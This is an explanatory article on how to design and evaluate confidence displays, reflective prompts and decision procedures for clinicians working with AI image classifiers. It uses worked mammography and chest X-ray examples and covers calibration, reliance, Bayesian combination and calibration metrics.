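# Designing confidence displays and reflective prompts for joint human and AI diagnosis

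## Joint diagnosis and the confidence each side reports

In joint diagnosis, a clinician reads a medical image and also sees an AI system's output for it. The clinician may be a radiologist with a mammogram, a dermatologist with a photograph of a mole, a pathologist with a tissue slide or an endoscopist watching live video of the bowel. The AI system is usually a classifier, a program trained on many labelled images to score new ones for disease. The clinician remains responsible for the diagnosis. AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on healthcare quality, calls the clinician "the final filter" and warns that people do not always review machine output well.

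A clinician who filters an AI system's results needs some way to tell good ones from bad ones. Published accuracy figures help little, because they are averages over thousands of images and she is judging only one. She can use the system's confidence in that case and her own, but either can mislead her.

### One mammogram, from image to report

In a hypothetical case, a woman of 58 attends routine breast screening, and a technician X-rays each breast from two angles. The images of the left breast show a small cluster of calcifications, white specks of calcium in the tissue. Most are harmless, but some are the first visible sign of cancer.

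The classifier processes the images and produces a score of 82 on a scale from 0 to 100. To turn that score into a call, somebody has to choose a threshold, the lowest score that the software counts as positive. Suppose the screening programme has set it at 70 because that flags the highest-scoring 5% of its mammograms. Since 82 is above the threshold, the software calls this mammogram suspicious.

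The AI's result then appears on the screen, in a form that differs a good deal between real products. In *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence on screening mammograms*, Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026) applied two systems to Norwegian mammograms. One gives a risk score from 0 to 100% and adds heatmap markings once the score reaches 10%. The other draws a square around the region of interest, coloured from green through yellow and orange to red as the risk increases. The radiologist in the invented case sees the number 82 and a red square around the specks.

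The radiologist had rated this mammogram 2, probably benign, on the Norwegian screening scale, which runs from 1 (normal) to 5 (high suspicion of malignancy). To settle the disagreement, she opens the mammogram from two years earlier, finds fewer specks on it, and recalls the woman for further tests. The recall, written into the final report, is the joint result. A biopsy later supplies the reference standard, the diagnosis that evaluators treat as true when they score readings.

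Access to earlier mammograms can change how radiologists judge a high software score. Martiniussen and colleagues had two radiologists review 120 mammograms that the software had scored in the top 5%, although the women developed no cancer in the following six years. The software had marked only calcifications in about 70% of them. The radiologists rated 93% of the mammograms as normal when they could compare them with earlier images, but only 58% when they could not. They knew that none of the women had cancer, which probably inflated both figures, but the difference gives some idea of what a clinician can add to a score.

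### Counting right and wrong calls

Whether 70 is a good threshold depends on many cases. These are invented counts for 10,000 screening mammograms, before any radiologist has looked at them:

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 70 or more | 60 (true positives) | 440 (false positives) | 500 |
| Score below 70 | 20 (false negatives) | 9,480 (true negatives) | 9,500 |
| Total | 80 | 9,920 | 10,000 |

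Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the software flags, here 60 of 80, or 75%. Specificity is the share of healthy women it does not flag, here 9,480 of 9,920, or 95.6%. Prevalence is the share of all the women who have cancer, here 0.8%. These counts are close to real screening figures. BreastScreen Norway's figures for 2017–2021 add up to 8 cancers per 1,000 examinations, including those found between screening rounds. Martiniussen and colleagues put the share of top-5% mammograms without cancer at slightly under 90%, compared with 88% in the table.

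The chance that a flagged woman has cancer depends on prevalence. If the same software, with the same sensitivity and specificity, were used in a clinic where 20% of the women had cancer, about 81% of the flagged women would have it, compared with 12% in screening. Low prevalence also makes accuracy a poor measure of performance. The software in the table classifies about 95.4% of the mammograms correctly, while a program that called every mammogram healthy would be correct for about 99.2%.

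Lowering the threshold catches more cancers but also flags more healthy women. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) summarises this trade-off across all thresholds. The curve plots sensitivity against the share of healthy cases flagged, and the area beneath it equals the chance that a randomly chosen cancer case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC depends on the cases as well as the software. In *Optimizing Artificial Intelligence Thresholds for Mammographic Lesion Detection*, one system reached 0.908 on lesions that radiologists found moderately or highly suspicious, and 0.685 on lesions of low suspicion.

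### Two models with equal accuracy

The score of 82 does not mean an 82% chance of cancer. In the column *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, lists this misreading among the mistakes that trainees must learn to avoid. *Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Support System on Screening Mammography Cases* shows how large the error can be. Among lesions that scored 75 or more, 40% were malignant, even though all of them had looked worrying enough for a biopsy.

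Confidence can be judged separately on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches actual frequency. With perfect calibration, 80% of the cases given 80% confidence turn out as stated. Discrimination, measured by AUC, is the ability to give diseased cases higher scores than healthy ones, whatever the absolute level of the scores. Two hypothetical models show how much calibration and discrimination can differ. Each reads the same 200 difficult mammograms, half of them with cancer, and diagnoses cancer whenever it estimates the probability to be above 50%.

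| Model | Stated chance of cancer | Images | Cancers among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 80% | 100 | 80 |
| Flat | 20% | 100 | 20 |
| Graded | 98% | 50 | 49 |
| Graded | 62% | 50 | 31 |
| Graded | 38% | 50 | 19 |
| Graded | 2% | 50 | 1 |

Both models are right on 160 of the 200 images, and both are perfectly calibrated. But the flat model reports 80% confidence in every call, so its confidence doesn't help identify the 40 wrong ones. The graded model makes 38 of its 40 errors on images where it gives a probability of 62% or 38%. Its AUC is 0.89, compared with 0.80 for the flat model.

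Suppose a radiologist reading alone is right on 76% of these images and is equally likely to be right on any of them. With the flat model, she can do no better than follow it every time, which gives 80%. With the graded model, she can follow it on the 100 images it scores at 98% or 2%, where it is right on 98, and trust her own reading on the other 100, where she is right on 76. That makes 174 of 200, or 87%. This gain assumes that the images on which the model is less accurate are no harder for her than the rest. If she were right on only 62% of those images, the total would fall back to 80%.

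Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested the same idea on people. They use the term metacognitive sensitivity for how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and they measure it with another AUC: the chance that a right answer carries more confidence than a wrong one. (The flat model would get 0.50 and the graded model 0.78.) Their 110 participants were members of the public recruited online, and the task was to say which colour of dot was most common in a three-second animation. Each participant answered, saw the answer and confidence of an AI assistant, and could then revise. Four of the assistants were equally accurate, at 66%:

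| Assistant's accuracy | Separation of right from wrong answers (AUC) | Participants' final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 78% |

In the last row, an assistant that was no more accurate than the participants, but whose confidence almost perfectly separated its right answers from its wrong ones, helped them as much as the best of the more accurate assistants. The increase from 0.50 to 0.76 in the second row is about the difference between the flat model and the graded one, but the participants gained only two percentage points from it, while the ideal radiologist gained seven. The groups were small and the participants judged dots rather than mammograms, but people probably get less from a confidence signal than is mathematically possible.

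The two properties also need different fixes. Developers can often correct calibration after training by remapping the scores, as Li and Steyvers note, but better separating right from wrong answers typically requires changing the model or its training. Clinicians' own confidence can be assessed for both properties with similar measures.

### How the pair succeeds and fails

Joint accuracy is the share of cases in which a clinician who has seen the AI result makes the correct final diagnosis. For the radiologist with the graded model, it was 87%. Complementarity is a joint accuracy higher than that of the clinician alone and of the AI alone. The 87% qualifies because the radiologist alone reached 76% and the AI alone reached 80%. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) treats complementarity as a yes-or-no property. A joint accuracy of 79% would not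 qualify, because it would be better than the radiologist alone but worse than the AI alone.

Automation bias occurs when a clinician accepts a wrong AI result that they would not have reached alone. In the invented mammogram example, this would happen if the specks are harmless and the radiologist would have let them pass, but she recalls the patient because of the score of 82. A falsely low score can do more damage. Pesapane describes an eye-tracking study from the University of Nottingham in which readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the software wrongly indicated no cancer. They looked less often, and for less time, at the images that contained cancer.

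Experience only partly protects radiologists from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly. Part of each drop comes from losing correct help, because the baseline is accuracy with correct suggestions, not unaided reading.

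Under-reliance, the opposite failure, means keeping one's own wrong diagnosis when the AI result shown is correct. In this case the specks are an early cancer, the software flags them, and the radiologist stays with her 2. This error attracts less attention than automation bias and may do more harm. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) pools ten datasets in which people made a choice, saw the AI's advice and could change their minds. It reports that the AI disagreed and was right in 21% of cases, and that people then adopted its answer only 34% of the time. The AI disagreed and was wrong in 13% of cases, and people kept their correct first choice in 80% of those. Under-reliance therefore led to a wrong final answer in roughly 14 of every 100 cases, and following wrong advice did so in roughly 3.

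Anchoring means sticking too closely to the first judgement or result. A radiologist who sees the AI's score of 82 before she opens the images may settle on a 4 where she would otherwise have given a 2. Anchoring can lead to automation bias if she sees the AI score first, or to under-reliance if she forms her own opinion first.

### The precedent of computer-aided detection

Mammography has already tried an older form of joint diagnosis, computer-aided detection (CAD), in which software marks suspicious spots for the radiologist to check. The US Food and Drug Administration approved CAD in 1998, Medicare raised its payments for it in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it on 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population, but the results of large studies were disappointing. NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007) summarises a study of 429,345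 mammograms in which CAD led to 32% more recalls and no clear gain in early detection. Radiologists had to consider about 2,000 false marks for every real cancer marked. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) compared 625,625 examinations and found a sensitivity of 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, at nearly equal specificity.

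Newer software has done better. In MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial with almost 106,000 women, sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% with standard reading by two radiologists, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*). According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the AI's scores determined whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram, and the AI also marked suspicious findings for them. The arrangement as a whole worked, but a designer cannot infer from the trial how much the marks contributed.

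### What a designer controls

A hospital that buys a classifier can rarely change how well it distinguishes cases with disease from those without, but it has more control over how the result is presented to the radiologist. The designer of that presentation controls the confidence shown, the explanation, the timing and the prompt.

Displayed confidence is what the screen conveys about how sure the AI is. For the invented mammogram, that could be the number 82, the word "high", a red square, or a note that 12 in 100 flagged women turn out to have cancer. All four are compatible with the same output, but radiologists would probably react to them differently.

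An explanation is meant to show what the result is based on. In imaging, the common form is the saliency heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the regions that most influenced the output. Pesapane cautions that a heatmap shows which regions mattered but not why, and can make a wrong result more convincing.

Timing refers to whether the AI's score of 82 appears before the radiologist looks at the case, while she reads it, or only after she has recorded her own rating of 2. The designer may withhold the score altogether for some cases.

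A reflective prompt is a question or required step that makes the clinician reconsider before the diagnosis is final. When the software reports a confidence of 82 and she reports a 2, the software could let her sign the report, or it could first ask her to name the finding that would change her mind.

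## Estimating how much better the pair could be than either alone

A display can rarely change a diagnosis on which the clinician and the AI already agree. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, had 223 dermatologists rate 24 images of skin lesions as benign or malignant, first alone and then with an AI's rating next to their own. The dermatologist's first answer agreed with the AI's in 3,399 readings, and in only nine of those did the dermatologist switch between benign and malignant after seeing the AI's answer. The other 1,953 readings, where they disagreed, account for nearly all of the AI's effect on accuracy.

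A designer can start estimating the possible gain from a display by counting the cases where the human and the AI disagreed and checking which one was right in each.

### What the disagreements are worth

*Beyond AI advice*, the analysis of ten datasets mentioned earlier, reports averages for this count. Four of the datasets are medical, two from dermatologists judging skin lesions and two from endoscopists judging growths in the bowel. The others cover tasks such as spotting deepfakes and fake hotel reviews.

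In 100 average cases, as noted earlier, only the AI was right in 21 and only the human in 13. The AI was right in 77 in total, so both were right in about 56 and both were wrong in about 10. People who saw the AI's answer adopted it in 34% of the 21 cases where only the AI was right, for 7.1 right answers, and kept their own in 80% of the 13 where only they were right, for another 10.4.

| Who decides | Right answers in the 34 disputed cases | Right answers in all 100 cases |
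|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 13 | 69 |
| Human who sees the AI's answer | 17.5 | 73.5 |
| AI alone | 21 | 77 |
| Perfect chooser | 34 | 90 |

The perfect chooser's score of 90 is an upper limit rather than a target, because nobody can always know whether the human or the AI is right. To show complementarity, the pair must score above 77, and the advised humans fell 3.5 points short of that.

With these numbers, a display that only prevents automation bias can't produce complementarity. Suppose a warning made people reject every wrong AI result, while they still adopted only 34% of the correct ones. They would get 20.1 of the disputed cases right, still below the AI's 21. The display also has to get people to adopt more of the correct results. If they went on rejecting 80% of the wrong ones, they would need to adopt just over half of the correct ones to beat the AI.

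These are averages over very different tasks. In four of the datasets, different people worked with and without advice, so the researchers had to infer how often advice changed someone's mind. A hospital should make its own count, separately for patients with and without the disease. In a screening programme where 0.8% of women have cancer, almost all disagreements concern healthy women, so a single total would hide the few that involve a cancer.

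### Two rates for reliance

Küper and colleagues use two rates to describe how clinicians handle disagreements with the AI. Relative AI reliance is how often clinicians switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their first answer when they were right and the AI was wrong.

| Situation | Readings | Final answer right | Rate |
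|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist wrong, AI right | 1,384 | 139 | 10.0% (relative AI reliance) |
| Dermatologist right, AI wrong | 569 | 487 | 85.6% (relative self-reliance) |

An evaluator needs both rates because a clinician could score 100% on the first by always following the AI, or on the second by always ignoring it, and would then score 0% on the other. The evaluator also needs to know how often each situation arises, which the rates don't include. Here, 36.5 of every 100 readings were disputed. The dermatologists got 11.7 of these right with advice, compared with 10.6 when they worked alone and 25.9 for the AI. Their overall accuracy rose by only one percentage point, to 65%, although the AI was right on 19 of the 24 images.

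The experiment's design may explain some of this reluctance. Küper and colleagues told the dermatologists that the AI was about 80% accurate, but they placed its rating at a random point between 15 and 25 points from the end of the scale. A more extreme rating was therefore no more likely to be right, so the dermatologists had no help in deciding which results to accept. The scoring also counted ratings from 41 to 60 as wrong, so a dermatologist who moved from 20 to 55 on a malignant lesion got no credit for moving towards the right answer.

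Clinicians can lose accuracy because they are too unwilling to change their minds or because they can't tell good advice from bad. *Beyond AI advice* separates these causes with a model from signal detection theory, which describes how people pick out a signal (here, correct advice) from noise. According to the study, people had both problems.

We can also use the model to estimate the effect of fixing only one problem. Suppose people remained as bad at telling right advice from wrong as the average rates imply, but their willingness to accept advice was at the level that maximizes accuracy. They would adopt about 91% of the correct opposing results and 82% of the wrong ones, and get about 21.5 of the 34 disputed cases right. That is hardly better than following the AI every time. Encouraging clinicians to trust an accurate AI could therefore bring the pair up to the AI's level, but getting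 well beyond it would take a display that helps them see which results to doubt.

### A benchmark without a display

A hospital could also use the AI without showing its result to the first clinician at all. *Beyond AI advice* tests such a procedure, the hybrid confirmation tree:

1. A clinician and the AI each diagnose the case without seeing the other's answer.
2. If they agree, their shared answer is final.
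3. If they disagree, a second clinician, who has not seen the AI's answer either, breaks the tie.

The researchers calculated how this would have performed by pairing people who had judged the same cases without AI. Across the ten datasets, the tree was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than people who saw the AI's advice. It also did better in most comparisons where the AI explained its answer. The advantage was smaller in most of the medical datasets:

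| Medical dataset | Advantage over advised clinicians | Cases needing a second clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, 109 dermatologists | 3.3 points | 33% |
| Skin lesions, 20 dermatologists | 4.7 points | 35% |
| Bowel growths, expert endoscopists | 2.2 points | 20% |
| Bowel growths, less experienced endoscopists | 1.1 points | 25% |

The estimate for the 20 dermatologists is very uncertain, ranging from 3.3 points worse to 12.1 points better. Across the ten datasets, between 20% and 49% of cases needed a tie-breaker. A clinic where one person normally reads each case would have to pay for that extra work. A screening programme that already pays two radiologists to read every mammogram might save some work.

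The tree does better because an independent second reader, brought in to break the tie, is more likely to side with a correct AI than the first reader is to adopt its answer. When the AI was right and the first human wrong, the tie-breaker chose the right answer 71% of the time, compared with 34% for people shown the advice. When the AI was wrong and the first human right, the tie-breaker was correct only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people shown the advice. On all the cases the AI got wrong, the tree was 11.9 points less accurate than advised humans. It was still more accurate overall because the AI was right on 77% of cases, and on those the tree was 10.4 points more accurate.

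The low figure of 47% suggests that people and the AI find many of the same cases difficult. If *h* is the accuracy of each human and *m* that of the AI, and their errors are independent, the tree's accuracy is

*hm* + *h*²(1 − *m*) + *h*(1 − *h*)*m*.

The first term covers cases where the first human and the AI are both right. The second covers those where the AI is wrong and both humans are right, and the third those where the first human is wrong but the AI and the tie-breaker are right. If humans are 69% accurate and the AI is 77% accurate, the formula gives about 81%. Using the tie-breakers' actual rates gives only about 77%, the same as the AI alone, so the tree doesn't guarantee complementarity.

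The tree's accuracy is still a useful benchmark for any display. An evaluator can calculate it from two unaided readings of each case and the AI's output, before anyone designs a screen. If clinicians using a new display do worse than the tree, the hospital may get more from a second opinion on the disputed cases than from the display. However, nobody ran the tree as a live procedure, and a tie-breaker who knows that every case she receives is disputed may read differently.

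### Combining two probabilities

The tree uses only yes-or-no answers. If the clinician and the AI each give a probability, their answers can be combined better, because a confident answer can count for more than a hesitant one. Bayes' rule gives the ideal way to combine them, and it is simplest in log-odds. The odds of a disease are its probability divided by the probability of its absence, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 80% has 1.39, and 20% has −1.39.

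If the clinician and the AI provide independent evidence, the rule is:

combined log-odds = clinician's log-odds + AI's log-odds − prior log-odds.

The prior is the probability of disease before anyone looks at the image, usually its prevalence among similar patients. Both probabilities already include the prior, so adding them counts it twice, and the subtraction removes the extra copy.

In an invented chest X-ray case, the radiologist puts the probability of an airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, at 30%, and the AI puts it at 70%. Among similar patients, 20% have one. The log-odds are −0.85 for the radiologist, 0.85 for the AI and −1.39 for the 20% prior. Adding the first two and subtracting the third gives combined log-odds of −0.85 + 0.85 + 1.39 = 1.39, or a probability of 80%.

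The radiologist and the AI both consider the opacity more likely than it is in the average patient. If their evidence is independent, each has found a separate reason for suspicion, and together these reasons support a higher probability than either estimate alone. Many people would instead expect an answer near 50%, the average of the two.

In practice, the evidence is not independent, because the radiologist and the AI have looked at the same X-ray and may be reacting to the same shadow. The AI's evidence is its log-odds minus the prior's, or 0.85 − (−1.39) = 2.24. If the radiologist's judgement already included half of that, only 1.12 is new, and the combined log-odds become −0.85 + 1.12 = 0.27, a probability of 57%.

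The right size for this correction depends on the AI and the clinicians. To estimate it, a hospital needs past cases with a known diagnosis, for which a clinician and the AI each gave a probability separately. It can then fit a statistical model that predicts the diagnosis from both probabilities. The rule also assumes that diagnoses given a 30% or 70% probability turn out to be correct 30% or 70% of the time, so the hospital has to fix any miscalibration first.

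### How radiologists combine them

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, compared this ideal with what radiologists actually do. Their 227 participants read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. For each possible finding, they gave a probability on a slider and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The AI, a 2019 academic model called CheXpert, gave its own probabilities for some of these findings.

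Participants saw the X-ray in one of four conditions: alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The researchers ran the experiment in three versions:

- In the first, 159 radiologists read 15 patients in each condition and never saw the same patient twice.
- In the second, 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, in four sessions at least two weeks apart.
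- In the third, 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the AI and then read them again with it.

The first version avoids any effect of memory. The other two show how the same radiologist judges the same X-ray with and without the AI. The researchers needed this comparison to estimate how much weight radiologists gave the AI. The data are public under the name Collab-CXR.

Most of these findings have no definitive test, so the reference standard was the average judgement of five experienced chest radiologists. The main analysis covered airspace opacity and abnormalities of the heart and the central part of the chest. The AI reached an AUC of 0.85 on these and outperformed 78% of the participants. Statistically combining the AI's probability with a radiologist's unaided estimate gave an AUC of 0.88. The possible gain was therefore large for a typical radiologist but fairly small for a hospital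 willing to rely on the AI alone.

On average, the radiologists got none of that gain. When they saw the AI's predictions, the distance between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18.3%, but their probabilities came no closer to the reference standard. Seeing the clinical history reduced the distance to the reference standard by 4.0%. Results for a wider set of findings are only slightly better. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) used the same data for all 15 findings with AI predictions and reports an accuracy of 90.1% without the AI and 90.6% with it.

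The average effect of about zero combines gains and losses. The AI helped when it was confident that a finding was absent and did harm when its probability was in the middle of the scale. It also helped radiologists who had been uncertain and harmed those who had been confident that nothing was there. Overall, 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI, and Martin links larger gains to better calibration among radiologists of similar accuracy.

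Agarwal and colleagues explain the pattern with two departures from the Bayesian rule. First, radiologists gave the AI too little weight. An ideal reader would give a weight of 1 to both her own log-odds and the new evidence from the AI. The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.88 for their own log-odds and 0.26 for the AI's evidence. In the invented case, those weights give log-odds of 0.88 × (−0.85) + 0.26 × 2.24 = −0.17, or a probability of 46%.

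| How the radiologist combines 30% and 70% | Result |
|---|---|
| Bayesian rule, independent evidence | 80% |
| Bayesian rule, half of the AI's evidence already counted | 57% |
| Average weights in the experiment | 46% |

The AI sometimes did harm because of the second departure, in which radiologists treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own. Underweighting can't explain the harm, because a radiologist who adjusts her assessment too little, but in the right direction, still ends up closer to the best answer than she began.

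Treating the AI's probability as independent evidence can move a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose she puts the probability of an opacity at 70%, the AI puts it at 40%, and the prior is again 20%. The AI's figure is above the prior, so if she treats it as independent, she becomes more confident. But the AI would usually give a higher score to an X-ray that looks so suspicious to her, so a score of only 40% may be a reason to lower her estimate. The researchers calculated that the naive and correct interpretations would change the estimate in opposite directions in 22.5% of assessments. In those assessments, seeing the AI's probability moved radiologists further from the reference standard, whereas an ideal reader would have moved closer.

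A radiologist can't tell from a bare "40%" what the AI's result adds to what she has already seen. If she first entered her own probability, software could work this out and show her the combined figure. But she might start adjusting her entries to get the result she wanted, a possibility that Agarwal and colleagues leave to future research.

They also calculated which cases a hospital should send to the AI, to a radiologist alone, or to a radiologist with the AI. Because radiologists used the AI's probabilities so poorly, few cases should go to a radiologist with the AI. For airspace opacity, if a missed finding was considered very harmful, the best policy involved a radiologist in 51% of cases, and in most of those the radiologist worked without the AI. They note that radiologists could behave differently once they knew the software was selecting their cases.

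The results held when the researchers recalibrated the radiologists' probabilities and when they paid some participants for accuracy. The sample had few X-rays on which the AI was confident that a finding was present, so the experiment provides little evidence about those cases. The radiologists also had only a short introduction to the AI, including 50 example cases, so the experiment can't show the effects of months of use and feedback.

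### Results from other studies

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, found a similar pattern in prostate MRI, with biopsy results as the reference standard. Eight radiologists diagnosed 75 cases alone, then saw the AI's prediction and could revise. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 66.2%, while the AI alone reached 69.3%. They disagreed with the AI on about 23 of the 75 cases and changed their diagnosis in only 20.4% of those.

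The researchers then tried to get the radiologists to rely on the AI more. After a break of at least 30 days, they told each radiologist how accurate the AI had been, and how accurate he or she had been with and without it. They also showed the AI's prediction at the start of each case. The radiologists followed the AI slightly more often, but their accuracy on the 50 cases used in both rounds was 64.7%, compared with 65.7% before. They now knew that the AI was more accurate overall, but not which of its predictions to accept.

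A majority vote among the eight AI-assisted radiologists produced complementarity in the first round, with an accuracy of 73.3%. It did not in the second round, when the vote reached 75.0% and the AI alone reached 76.0%. Even if the first result can be repeated, few hospitals could have eight radiologists read every scan.

Complementarity is rare outside medicine too. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 and measured differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that people with AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the human and the AI working alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when the human was better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

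*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the meta-analysis's results also varied by type of task, with losses when people made decisions and gains when they created content. The meta-analysis found no clear overall effect among the studies from 2022 and 2023, which left open the possibility that newer systems or better designs were closing the gap.

Later evidence gives little support to that hope. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a follow-up that updates itself as new studies appear, puts the combination's benefit over humans alone at g = 0.53, based on 1,955 results. Only 171 of those results included a measurement of the AI alone. In these, the combination was again worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). The loss has persisted but not clearly grown, since that interval includes the 2024 estimate. Results vary enormously between studies,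 so the average can't predict how a particular display will perform.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after an AI recommendation, also found that they tend to give AI too little weight, and compared its results with the radiologists' data.

Behaviour in a working hospital may be different. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) found that disagreement between radiologists and an AI that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, fell sharply after a hospital introduced the AI, and then levelled off. The radiologists may have learned when the AI was right, or they may have started deferring to it. Follow-up scans can't fully show which happened. When radiologists had diagnosed a clot that the AI did not detect, the radiologist and the AI agreed that there was no clot in 54% of the follow-up scans, but a clot may have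 dissolved in the meantime.

A hospital that wants to estimate the possible gain should collect independent readings before it switches the AI on. Afterwards, a low rate of disagreement could mean that clinicians have become more accurate, or that they have begun to repeat the AI's mistakes.

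## Measuring how well clinicians' confidence matches their accuracy

A hospital can also use the independent readings it collects before switching the AI on to check whether its clinicians know when they are likely to be wrong. It only has to ask for a probability with each diagnosis. A radiologist who disagrees with the AI has to weigh its result against her own, and she will give her own too much weight if she is 90% sure of diagnoses that turn out to be right 75% of the time.

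### Collecting and plotting the probabilities

An evaluator can measure a clinician's calibration in four steps:

1. The clinician reads each case before any AI result appears and enters the probability of disease, from 0 to 100%.
2. Once the evaluator has the reference standard for every case, she sorts the probabilities into bins, such as 0–20%, 20–40% and so on.
3. For each bin, she calculates the average stated probability and the share of cases that really had the disease.
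4. She plots the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed share on the vertical axis.

With perfect calibration, the points lie on the diagonal. The line is often flatter, because fewer than 90% of the cases a clinician rates at 90% have the disease, and more than 10% of the cases she rates at 10% do. This pattern is called over-extremity, meaning that her probabilities are closer to 0 or 1 than her ability to tell cases apart justifies.

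Small choices in how researchers collect confidence ratings can distort the result. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, collected probabilities on a slider with no starting position, so that participants would not anchor on one. They also paid bonuses under a rule that made honesty the best strategy. A penalty equal to the squared error also rewards honesty. Someone who believes that a disease is 70% likely expects a penalty of 0.21 if she says 70%, and 0.30 if she says 100%.

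Clinicians also need to know how common the disease is in the test set, because it is usually far more common there than in a clinic. A radiologist used to screening, where cancer is rare, might give low probabilities to every mammogram in a set where half the women have it. She would look badly calibrated because nobody had told her how common cancer was in the set.

The bin edges also affect these measures, because people like round numbers, and a stated 20% could belong to either of two bins if 20% is the edge between them. Hegeman, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, calculated their measures with edge values in the lower bin, then in the upper bin, and took the average.

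### One reader and ten cases

Suppose a radiologist reads ten difficult mammograms, six of them from patients with cancer, and uses only three different probabilities. Each probability can then have its own bin.

| Stated probability of cancer | Mammograms | With cancer | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| 60% | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| 10% | 4 | 1 | 25% |

The **confidence gap** is a clinician's average confidence minus her accuracy. Her confidence is the probability she gives to the answer she chose, so if she puts the chance of cancer at 10%, she is 90% confident that there is none. If she is 90% confident on eight mammograms and 60% confident on two, her average confidence is 84%. If she is right on eight of the ten, her accuracy is 80% and the gap is 4 percentage points, which means she is slightly overconfident.

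That small figure hides two larger errors that partly cancel out. She was overconfident on the eight mammograms where she felt sure and underconfident on the other two. **Expected calibration error** (ECE) avoids the cancelling by ignoring the direction of each error. It is the average distance between stated and observed shares, with each bin weighted by its number of cases:

ECE = 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.20, or 20 percentage points.

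Some evaluators bin confidence in the chosen answer instead of the probability of disease, as *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* does for AI systems. The two versions give the same result in this example but often differ, so a report should state which one it uses.

The **Brier score** is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for cancer and 0 for no cancer. A confident mistake costs a lot: the healthy woman to whom the radiologist gave 90% adds 0.81 to the total, while each correct 90% adds only 0.01. Her total is 2.00 over ten mammograms, for a Brier score of 0.20. (It equals the ECE only by coincidence.) Lower is better, and the score splits into three parts:

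Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

- Reliability is the average squared distance between stated and observed shares. Despite its name, it measures error, so 0 is perfect. Here it is 0.4 × 0.15² + 0.2 × 0.40² + 0.4 × 0.15² = 0.05.
- Resolution is the average squared distance between each bin's observed share and the overall share of 60%. It rises as she gets better at separating cancers from healthy cases. Here it is 0.4 × 0.15² + 0.2 × 0.40² + 0.4 × 0.35² = 0.09.
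- Uncertainty depends only on the share of cancers in the set: 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. This is also the score of a reader who says 60% every time.

The parts combine to give a score of 0.05 − 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.20. If the radiologist had stated the observed shares of 75%, 100% and 25%, her score would have been 0.15, although she would have been no better at telling the mammograms apart. She would have to get better at that to score below 0.15.

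None of these figures shows whether her probabilities are too extreme or too timid. The **linear-in-log-odds curve** does. It fits a straight line to log-odds, which the previous section used to combine a radiologist's probability with the AI's:

log-odds of the observed share = slope × log-odds of the stated probability + intercept.

A slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 mean perfect calibration. A slope below 1 means that the reader's probabilities are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means that she is less certain than she could be. A positive intercept means that her probabilities of disease are generally too low. The radiologist's 90% corresponds to odds of 9 to 1, but the observed odds in that bin were 3 to 1. The log-odds are 2.20 and 1.10, so the slope is 0.5. Her 10% bin gives the same slope.

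The evaluator fits the curve by logistic regression on the individual cases, without bins. She has to replace answers of 0% and 100% with something like 1% and 99%, because their log-odds are infinite. The slope can be very low. Hegeman and colleagues recruited 300 members of the public to spot cancerous white blood cells, and the participants' average slope was about 0.28 at the start. At that slope, and with an intercept of zero, a stated 90% corresponds to a real frequency of about 65%.

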